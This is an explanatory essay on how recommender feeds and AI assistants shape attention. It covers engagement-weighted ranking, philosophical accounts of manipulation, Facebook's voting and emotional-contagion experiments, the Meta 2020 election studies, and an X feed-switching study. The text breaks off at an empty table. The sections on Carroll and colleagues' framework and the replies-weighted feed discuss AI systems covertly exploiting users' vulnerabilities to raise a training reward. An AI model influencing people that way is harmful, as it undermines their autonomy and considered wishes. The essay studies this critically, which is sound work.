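# How recommender systems and AI assistants shape attention and preferences without coercion

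## What a feed optimizes, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, using predictions about that person. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, X, Instagram and TikTok, pick the next video on YouTube, and sort films on Netflix and possible partners on Tinder. AI assistants, the chatbots that answer questions and give advice, increasingly influence the same choices through conversation. Neither forces users to do anything, since they can close the app or ignore the advice, but both can change how people spend their time, what they want and what they decide. Researchers have measured some of these effects, and courts and regulators have begun to act on them, but there is little agreement on which kinds of influence are objectionable or why.

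The name "recommender system" dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited a special section of the journal *Communications of the ACM* on software that uses some people's evaluations to help others find relevant items. A blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, objects that the name makes a mechanism of influence sound like a mere suggestion.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

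*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which to display to a user. Most large platforms do this in roughly the same steps. The platform first removes items that break its rules, then uses a quick and fairly crude filter to gather candidates from what remains. On YouTube, this filter cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. On X, according to its code documentation, the candidates are posts by accounts the user follows and posts that a model retrieves from the rest of the network.

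A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each candidate. It extrapolates from how similar users treated similar posts. The philosopher Brown (2026) explains in *Recommended Selves* that past behaviour usually counts for more in judging similarity between users than age, place or social network. The software combines the predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the results so that a single author doesn't fill the screen. Finally, it records how the user reacts and uses that data in the next round of predictions, so each feed depends partly on what earlier feeds showed her.

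The result is an algorithmic feed. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

The score is normally a weighted sum:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user takes a certain action on this post, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Brown reproduces an illustrative version from Thorburn and colleagues, with weights of 1 for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, plus 4 times the expected viewing time. These are all forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour that most feeds aim to increase. The formula also subtracts points for the probability that a post is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. But the score still measures value as the company defines it. The Knight-Georgetown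 Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the whole process as recommending the items most advantageous to a platform's goals.

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of a woman's feed, a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's provocative remark about local politics. She is more likely to like the photo but more likely to reply to the remark. A like has a weight of 1.

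| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 3 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Provocative remark | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

The photo comes first at a reply weight of 3, the two tie at 5, and the remark comes first at 10. The woman and the predictions about her are the same in both columns, and somebody at the company has changed only the reply weight.

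The ten-to-one ratio was X's own as of summer 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian trade site, that X had added its working weights to its public code on 13 August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, among about sixty predictions per post. Copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like, and reporting a post has a weight of minus 234. These weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of people who already have, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that without a huge weight they would barely affect a post's ranking. Part of the tenfold weight on replies similarly makes up for the fact that people reply less often than they like, so it doesn't show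 that X values a reply exactly ten times as much.

Any such list also goes out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release, observed that platforms change their weights often. Mick, a user who keeps a running commentary on the newer code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports a weight of 0.708 for a like some months after August and says the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 to 55.72.

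### Doing, saying and wishing

Engagement is evidence of what economists call a revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. The two can differ. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also described second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish the craving would go away.

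Recommender research mostly works with the first of these. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure success with metrics such as click-through rates, and so treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this kind of inference in the 1970s. An observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen argued that finding out requires other sources, such as introspection and discussion.

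Brown applies the objection to a feed. A user scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy videos like it. It may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two. She may think it a waste of time and wish she had seen the one she skipped, or something else altogether. She may have hated it and watched anyway, or she may not have been watching at all because her husband started talking to her. She wants more of the same only in the first case, but the feed records the same twelve seconds in all six and becomes more likely to show similar videos.

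There is experimental evidence for this gap. Brown cites a study in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people hard-to-override screen-time limits. Without being paid to use them, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many people, then, use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. The result doesn't show whether they would also want a different selection of posts, which is harder to test.

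The common defence of recommenders, that they give users what they want, has some merit. Almost anyone would prefer their own YouTube recommendations to a random selection from the same catalogue, and users who dislike their recommendations can give negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on such feedback in Twitter's formula because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. Brown concedes that many users ignore the controls they already have. Brown also thinks people can learn something about themselves from their feeds, and cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters.

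Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, reply that the defence amounts to a poor moral theory. It assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off and that recommenders estimate those preferences. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Brown's own, narrower reply is that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because clicks and viewing time don't contain the information needed to serve them.

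"By design" seems right for a feed that uses only behaviour, but it is less clear for real feeds, which can also use surveys and "not interested" buttons. How badly a given feed serves its users' considered wishes depends on what data the company collects and how much weight it gives that data. Comparing the feed with a random draw isn't enough to defend it, because the relevant comparison is with a feed that took stated preferences seriously. A feed may also change the wants that its defenders use to measure its success.

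### Four kinds of influence

A feed could be based on a wrong estimate of what its users want without manipulating anyone. Manipulation is one kind of influence, and it is easiest to understand when compared with related concepts.

Coercion gets someone to act by force or threat, which removes the alternatives or makes them unacceptable. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the other person can evaluate; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the person should end up authentically endorsing the new belief. Coercion and persuasion are both usually open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a deliberate change in how someone's options appear, meant to steer them towards a better choice while leaving every option available. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out and putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Manipulation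 has no agreed definition, but roughly, it works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, often without the person noticing.

The account of manipulation that writers on technology cite most often comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become so. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as the pull of what others have chosen, and personal circumstances, such as debt or loneliness. On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works on a bias outside the diner's awareness.

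Susser and colleagues argue that digital platforms are well suited to this kind of influence because they gather data that expose people's weak points, adapt to each user in real time, and become so familiar that users stop noticing them. As an example, they cite internal Facebook documents that an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017. The documents concerned the company's alleged ability to detect from teenagers' activity when they felt insecure, "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at teenagers.

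Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy, a person's capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. On this view, manipulating someone for their own good still harms them, even if the benefit outweighs the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that people can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology undermines users' autonomy has to show it empirically.

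Another objection is that plenty of manipulation is done openly. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping and similar tactics are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence, but that is hard to believe of the teenager's nagging.

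Noggle sorts the rival accounts of manipulation into three rough groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, but that covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages if read strictly, and includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative, if read loosely. Others think it is trickery that induces a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or misplaced attention, which leaves out nagging. A third group thinks it is pressure that stops short of coercion, which accounts for nagging but doesn't fit misdirection well. Noggle proposes that all manipulation induces some mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen has given up on strict definitions and treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary.

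Every feed has to put something first, and even a chronological one favours people who post often, but that doesn't excuse every way of ordering a feed. Designers might borrow this excuse from defenders of nudges, and the survey also answers it. Some jostling is unavoidable on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

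In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break manipulation into four axes rather than giving a single definition, and they find each axis hard to measure.

- *Incentive.* A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions through the person's state to the reward. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system may never learn to exploit it.
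- *Intent.* A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This is a claim about how the system works and implies nothing about a mind. There is no agreed test for it.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, partly because the question itself invites a yes.
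- *Harm.* One common approach asks whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. That needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline is contentious: a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all.

### One feed, several verdicts

Some months after the company raised the weight on replies, the woman with the holiday photo still opens the app for news of her friends. Early on she answered a few provocative remarks, which raised the system's estimate of how likely she was to reply to such posts, and now they crowd the top of her feed. She spends fifty minutes a day there, up from twenty, and says when asked that she wishes she didn't. Every post is genuine, and she knows that software picks them. The staff who changed the weight wanted livelier conversation and never thought about people like her.

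Nobody has coerced her, and nobody has offered her a reason to stay. The accounts of manipulation divide as follows.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on this feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Intentional, covert exploitation of a vulnerability | Doubtful: nobody meant to exploit her |
| Trickery (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | A false belief, unfitting emotion or misplaced attention | Yes, if misplaced attention is enough and nobody need have seen it as a fault |
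| Pressure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | A cost for refusing, short of coercion | No: she can leave at no cost |
| Induced mistake (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | An error, such as acting against one's better judgment | Probably yes |

Michael Klenk's account most firmly supports calling a feed manipulative. It holds that manipulators use whatever method works and are indifferent to whether it reveals any reason for the other person to act. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this view to recommenders. A ranking built purely on predicted replies fits the description closely, even if no one wanted to trick the user.

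Of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues use, incentive is plainly present. Covertness is partial, because she knows that software ranks the posts but not that her own replies led it to show her quarrels. Whether she was harmed depends on the baseline. She may have lost half an hour a day compared with using a chronological feed, but perhaps nothing compared with using a competitor's algorithmic feed.

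Most of the disagreement is about intent. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit, her feed doesn't manipulate her, even if its effects closely resemble those of a person who had that intention. One response is to drop the requirement. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that used a harmful tactic once, while trying things at random, would then count as a manipulator. Their functional notion of intent avoids this problem, but it probably excludes her feed, since software that scores each post on the next reply does no planning about her habits. A system that optimized her behaviour over months might have intent in this sense. Other philosophers accept that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence.

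*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can get its incentive and intention to manipulate from its designer. Her feed's designers had no such intention, but the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that even a person can manipulate without fully intending to, if they want someone to do something and are reckless about how they bring it about. Noggle's survey applies this idea to software, where an algorithm could count as manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it. This looks like the most workable position for feeds, since investigators can find out what a company knew and what it checked. It gets harder to apply as systems grow more autonomous and do things that their designers could not have foreseen with reasonable care.

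Legislators can't wait for philosophers to settle this, and they can choose between two broad kinds of rule. A harm-based rule applies only once someone has shown a defined harm, or a sufficient likelihood of it. A design rule requires or forbids a product feature whether or not anyone shows harm in the particular case. Under a harm-based rule, a regulator who objected to the woman's feed would have to show what it did to her, or to users like her, compared with some alternative. If a design rule banned feeds that scroll without end, for instance, the regulator would only have to check whether the app had one. But a design rule also takes the feature away from people it never hurt.

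## Facebook's experiments on its users, 2010 to 2020

Facebook can make that kind of comparison far more easily than a regulator can. It can show different versions of its site to randomly chosen groups of users and record what each group does. Because the groups are random, a difference between them too large to be luck must come from the versions. The best-known of these experiments, which Facebook ran between 2010 and 2020, tested its influence on voting, emotional expression and political attitudes.

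### A notice on election day

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every adult in the country who opened Facebook saw a notice at the top of the feed encouraging them to vote. About 60 million people saw a version with a link for finding a polling place, a button marked "I Voted", a count of the users who had pressed it, and photographs of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 saw the same notice without the photographs, and 613,096 saw no notice. All of them took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

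Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) found in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that adding friends' photographs to the notice raised the share of people who pressed the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. People may press a button like that to look good in front of their friends, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to find out who had actually voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no notice (standard error 0.17 points, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.72). The notice without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

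The researchers also asked whether the notice affected the friends of the people who saw it. They counted a pair of friends as close if the pair was in the top fifth for how often they interacted on the site, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. For each close friend who saw the notice with photographs, a user's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends had no detectable effect. To see whether luck could explain this, the researchers kept the friendship network the same and repeatedly reshuffled who had received which notice. In 95% of the reshuffled versions, the apparent effect lay between −0.181 and 0.174, so the real estimate is above that range, but not far above it.

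Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, or 0.14% of the voting-age population in total. More than four-fifths of that total depends on the effect through friends.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when far more campaign messages competed for people's attention. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to voting records. They estimated an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as randomly assigned, including people who were assigned to see the notice but never logged in that day. Turnout was 74.08% in the group assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% in the control group, a gap that could easily be chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether people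 had voted in 2010, which makes the comparison more precise, the effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the experiment added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

The direct effect replicated reasonably well, at a few tenths of a percentage point. The role of friends is less certain. Friends accounted for more than four extra votes per direct vote in 2010 and two in 2012, when closeness was defined more strictly. The 2012 experiment also tested ordinary feed posts reporting that a friend had voted, and these had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people who saw them.

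The notice was open about its purpose and was closer to a nudge than to the manipulation that Susser and colleagues describe. It had little to do with ranking because it appeared above the feed. Facebook's next well-known experiment changed the feed itself, and users had no way to notice.

### Withholding emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of people who used the site in English. The experiment involved 689,003 people, and Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. Whenever some users loaded their feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, and for other users the same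 applied to negative posts. Omitted posts stayed on the pages of the friends who wrote them and could still appear in the feed on another visit.

Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so withholding positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as withholding negative ones. Each treatment group therefore had its own control group, which lost a matching share of posts at random. The researchers needed these controls to separate the effect of seeing less emotion from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

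When Facebook withheld positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it withheld negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome, so that they can compare different outcomes. The largest effect here was 0.02 s.d., which would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to just short of the 51st percentile.

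People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. This got less attention than the change in tone, but it may matter more to how feeds work. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and a company that wants users to keep posting would learn from it that they write less when it withholds emotional posts.

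Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence "our own moods", but they had stronger evidence that users' words changed than that their moods did, because they did not ask participants how they felt. The paper points out that the word-counting software's results correlate with self-reported well-being, but a correlation across people doesn't guarantee that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling. Word counts can also mislead, since a post that says "not happy" contains a positive word. And people adjust what they write to suit their company. A user whose feed looks gloomy might tactfully put off posting about a holiday without feeling any different.

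The researchers argue that simple mimicry can't explain everything, because withholding negative posts made people write more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. That is a good argument against copying, but tact would produce the same pattern. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Its wording is more careful, describing this as contagion of emotional *expression*. The two studies used quite different methods and both suggest that tone spreads, but neither measured mood.

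Later experiments asked people how they felt and found small improvements, but they tested leaving Facebook rather than changing the feed. Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 s.d. better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 s.d. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its result with earlier ones and found an average improvement of 0.05 s.d.

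The public argument in 2014 was mostly about consent. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules for human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company did not have to follow federal rules on such research, and he stood by the decision to publish. But he wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

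The claim of informed consent is hard to accept in any ordinary sense, because agreeing to a general policy doesn't tell users that a company is about to hide their friends' cheerful posts. But Facebook changes its ranking all the time without asking, and if the objection applies to this experiment, it applies to those changes too. Some researchers responded by studying feeds without altering them. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical problem and studied what Twitter users had happened to see, though this method gives up the main advantage of random assignment.

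### When small effects add up

Kramer and colleagues argued that their tiny effects mattered because Facebook was so large, and cited the voting study in support. Even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, they wrote, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This argument is often correct, but it depends on details that are easy to overlook.

The basic sum multiplies the average effect by the number of people exposed. In the voting study, 0.39 points times 60 million people gives about 234,000 votes. Bond and colleagues claimed only 60,000 direct votes because they counted only the kind of user they could match to a voting record. They had records from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the sum is roughly:

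6.3 million × 0.0039 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 61,000

This treats the effect on everyone who couldn't be matched as zero, which is cautious.

A total this size can decide a close election if enough of the extra votes go to one candidate. The researchers mention Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and so the presidency, by 537 votes. In a state with six million adults, the notice's estimated effect of 0.14% would mean 8,400 extra voters. If they split 52 to 48, the favoured candidate gains 336 votes, not enough to overturn a margin of 537. If they split 55 to 45, the gain is 840, which is enough. If a company showed the notice only to one party's supporters, nearly all 8,400 votes would go the same way. The total is the same in each case, so estimating its effect on an election requires knowing who received the message.

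Opposing influences cause a similar problem. If a feed makes some users angrier at politicians and others calmer, it can affect many people and still have an average effect near zero. That average might hide real harm to the angrier group, but nobody can infer a large shift in public opinion from the size of the audience.

How long an effect lasts also matters. A notice on election day needs to work for only a few hours, but one week of slightly altered word use tells us little about a user's mood a month later. A small change in word use also can't decide an outcome the way a small change in votes can when the margin is 537. More users means more slightly gloomier posts, but each user still writes about one fewer positive word in a thousand. The researchers reply that emotions affect physical health, so a small shift across a population could still matter. That would be true if the shift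 were in emotions and lasted, but the experiment established neither.

Finally, the calculation multiplies the uncertainty as well as the effect. The confidence interval for the 2010 notice implies between 9,000 and 111,000 direct votes, and the one for 2012 implies between 11,000 and 160,000. The estimate of 280,000 votes through friends is even less certain. In the reshuffled networks, where any apparent influence between friends was due to chance, totals as high as about 190,000 were within the normal range.

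### The 2020 election studies

For its studies of the 2020 presidential election, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, asked people for consent before experimenting on them. It worked with 17 outside academics, who took no money from it. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed to monitor its independence, called the studies rigorous and ethical. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) also quotes him as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

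Asking for consent limited who took part. Iyer reports that Facebook advertised the research to 14.6 million users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to join. Three of the experiments changed some volunteers' feeds for about three months around the election.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Science* later printed a correction to the paper (Guess, 2024). *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a second experiment, which removed every reshared post. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a third, with a sample of 23,377 people. It demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics, whether or not the posts were political. The researchers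 used the strongest demotion that didn't leave some users with a nearly empty feed.

| Feed | Share from like-minded sources | Share from the other political side | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Much less |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | About 5% less |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | No significant change |

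The rest of each feed came from sources with no clear leaning. The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts by almost half, but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It held users' attention less well than the ranked feed. According to Iyer, they liked, commented and reshared less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes and beliefs, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as 0.12 standard deviations on all eight. They also checked 272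 combinations of outcome and subgroup, such as people with more extreme views, and found no significant effects.

They offer some sensible explanations. Only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political. The experiment cut the average participant's like-minded posts from 143 a day to 92, and perhaps only a handful of the 51 removed were about politics. People also get political information from television, friends and elsewhere, and it is hard to change anyone's mind in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Participants were also more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly undid the treatment.

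The deactivation experiment paid people to stay off the platform altogether. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay away for the six weeks before election day. The others got $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. Some people in the treatment group logged in anyway, on roughly 15 to 20% of days, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the treatment and control groups to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

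People who left Facebook put about a quarter of the time they saved into Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Their political participation was 0.167 s.d. lower, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Their knowledge of recent news was also 0.098 s.d. lower. They may have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* likewise reports lower news knowledge among participants whose feeds had no reshares. People do seem to learn some news from Facebook, possibly along with some falsehoods.

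Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook had no significant effect on affective polarization, opinions about issues such as immigration and policing, turnout, or belief that the election was legitimate. It seemed to reduce support for Donald Trump by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden, but this result fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

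Meta welcomed the results of the first papers. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence that social media causes harmful… polarization", according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. He also said there was little evidence of any meaningful effect on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, a claim that goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

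### A control group that changed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, soon questioned one of the most quoted findings, that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological one. Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures. So for part of the experiment, their control group used a ranked feed that limited misinformation more than usual.

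Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed news articles to estimate the size of the change. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by independent ratings of their accuracy. From election day until early March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

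A rough calculation suggests the emergency measures don't account for the whole difference between the feeds. By the original figures, the ranked feed showed 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 that a chronological feed of the same size would show. If the measures had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, the number without them would have been about 78, still below 100. The drop also began almost six weeks into the experiment, so it affected only part of the results. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden a larger effect of the measures. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. The ordinary algorithm may well have shown fewer untrustworthy items than a chronological feed, but the difference was probably smaller than the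 paper reported.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". This caveat makes clear that the experiment did not test all possible feeds. It doesn't really answer Bagchi and colleagues, because it concerns only the alternative feed and their complaint is about the ranked feed that served as the baseline.

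The dispute affects how people use the research. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. Bagchi and colleagues cite it as an example of how others have read the Facebook result. Both sides could be partly right. If the emergency measures worked, then ranking can reduce misinformation, but whether it does so in an ordinary month depends on choices that Meta can reverse without telling anyone. Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm, even though the academics had registered their plans in advance.

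This objection applies less to the other feed experiments. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups kept the ranked feed, so the emergency measures applied to both. The measures may still have reduced polarizing material across the whole platform, leaving less for any experiment to remove.

### What a null result can rule out

These experiments rule out the popular claim that ranked feeds produce large amounts of partisan hostility from week to week, hostility that would fade soon after the ranking stopped. If that were true, three months of a chronological feed should have reduced it. The results are also evidence against chronological feeds as a quick cure for polarization. In 2020 they didn't reduce it, and they showed people more untrustworthy content.

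Experiments that found no significant effect could still have missed small ones, however, and small effects can matter across a large population. The deactivation experiment could rule out only changes in turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points. The 2010 voting notice raised turnout by 0.39 points, and the deactivation experiment would most likely have missed an effect of that size in 2020. The possible shift away from Trump could be chance, but if it was real, a shift that size would matter in a close state.

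Allcott and colleagues' best estimate is that leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced affective polarization by 0.031 s.d., with a confidence interval from almost nothing to 0.062. They also cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. Five weeks away from Facebook might therefore have undone anywhere from almost none of that growth to three years of it. Multiplying the five-week figure by the number of weeks people have used Facebook would be wrong, since nobody knows whether such effects accumulate. The trend began decades before Facebook existed, which is a good reason to doubt that Facebook is the main cause, but the experiment can't settle that question by itself.

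The experiments were limited partly because they changed only individual participants' feeds. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds and kept posting and resharing what they saw there. Politicians and news outlets still wrote for an audience that the algorithm selected. If ranking makes politics nastier by rewarding nasty posts, most of that effect would reach both the treatment and control groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Turning the algorithm off for a whole country might have quite different results.

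The participants were also volunteers, mostly established users, and the experiments took place near the end of an unusually intense campaign. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation experiment, and 19,857 took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age or party, but not for everything that makes someone willing to give up Facebook for $150. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, never increased it. They note that increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized.

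The most important limit is that the participants had already used Facebook for years. Someone whose opinions hardened in 2016 may keep them in 2020 whatever her feed looks like. The researchers found no difference between newer and older users, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they say the design can't capture effects that built up over years. A chronological feed also draws on the accounts a user follows, and earlier recommendations may have helped her choose them. Those accounts remain when the algorithm is removed. The experiment didn't test the reverse change, switching an algorithm on. Researchers later did this on X, and users' political views changed.

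## X's feed and its users' political views

In 2023, every X user could choose between two tabs. "For you", the default, showed an algorithmic feed, and "Following" showed a chronological one. Researchers could therefore pay people to switch tabs without asking the company. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants gave up the algorithmic feed, as in the Facebook experiment, and others started using it.

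### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey. At that point 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds, whatever they had used before, and offered $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people returned.

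The study amounts to two experiments, because the researchers compared switchers only with people who had started on the same feed. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. The reported effects are intention-to-treat, so they include people who returned to their original feed.

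| Answer or behaviour after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
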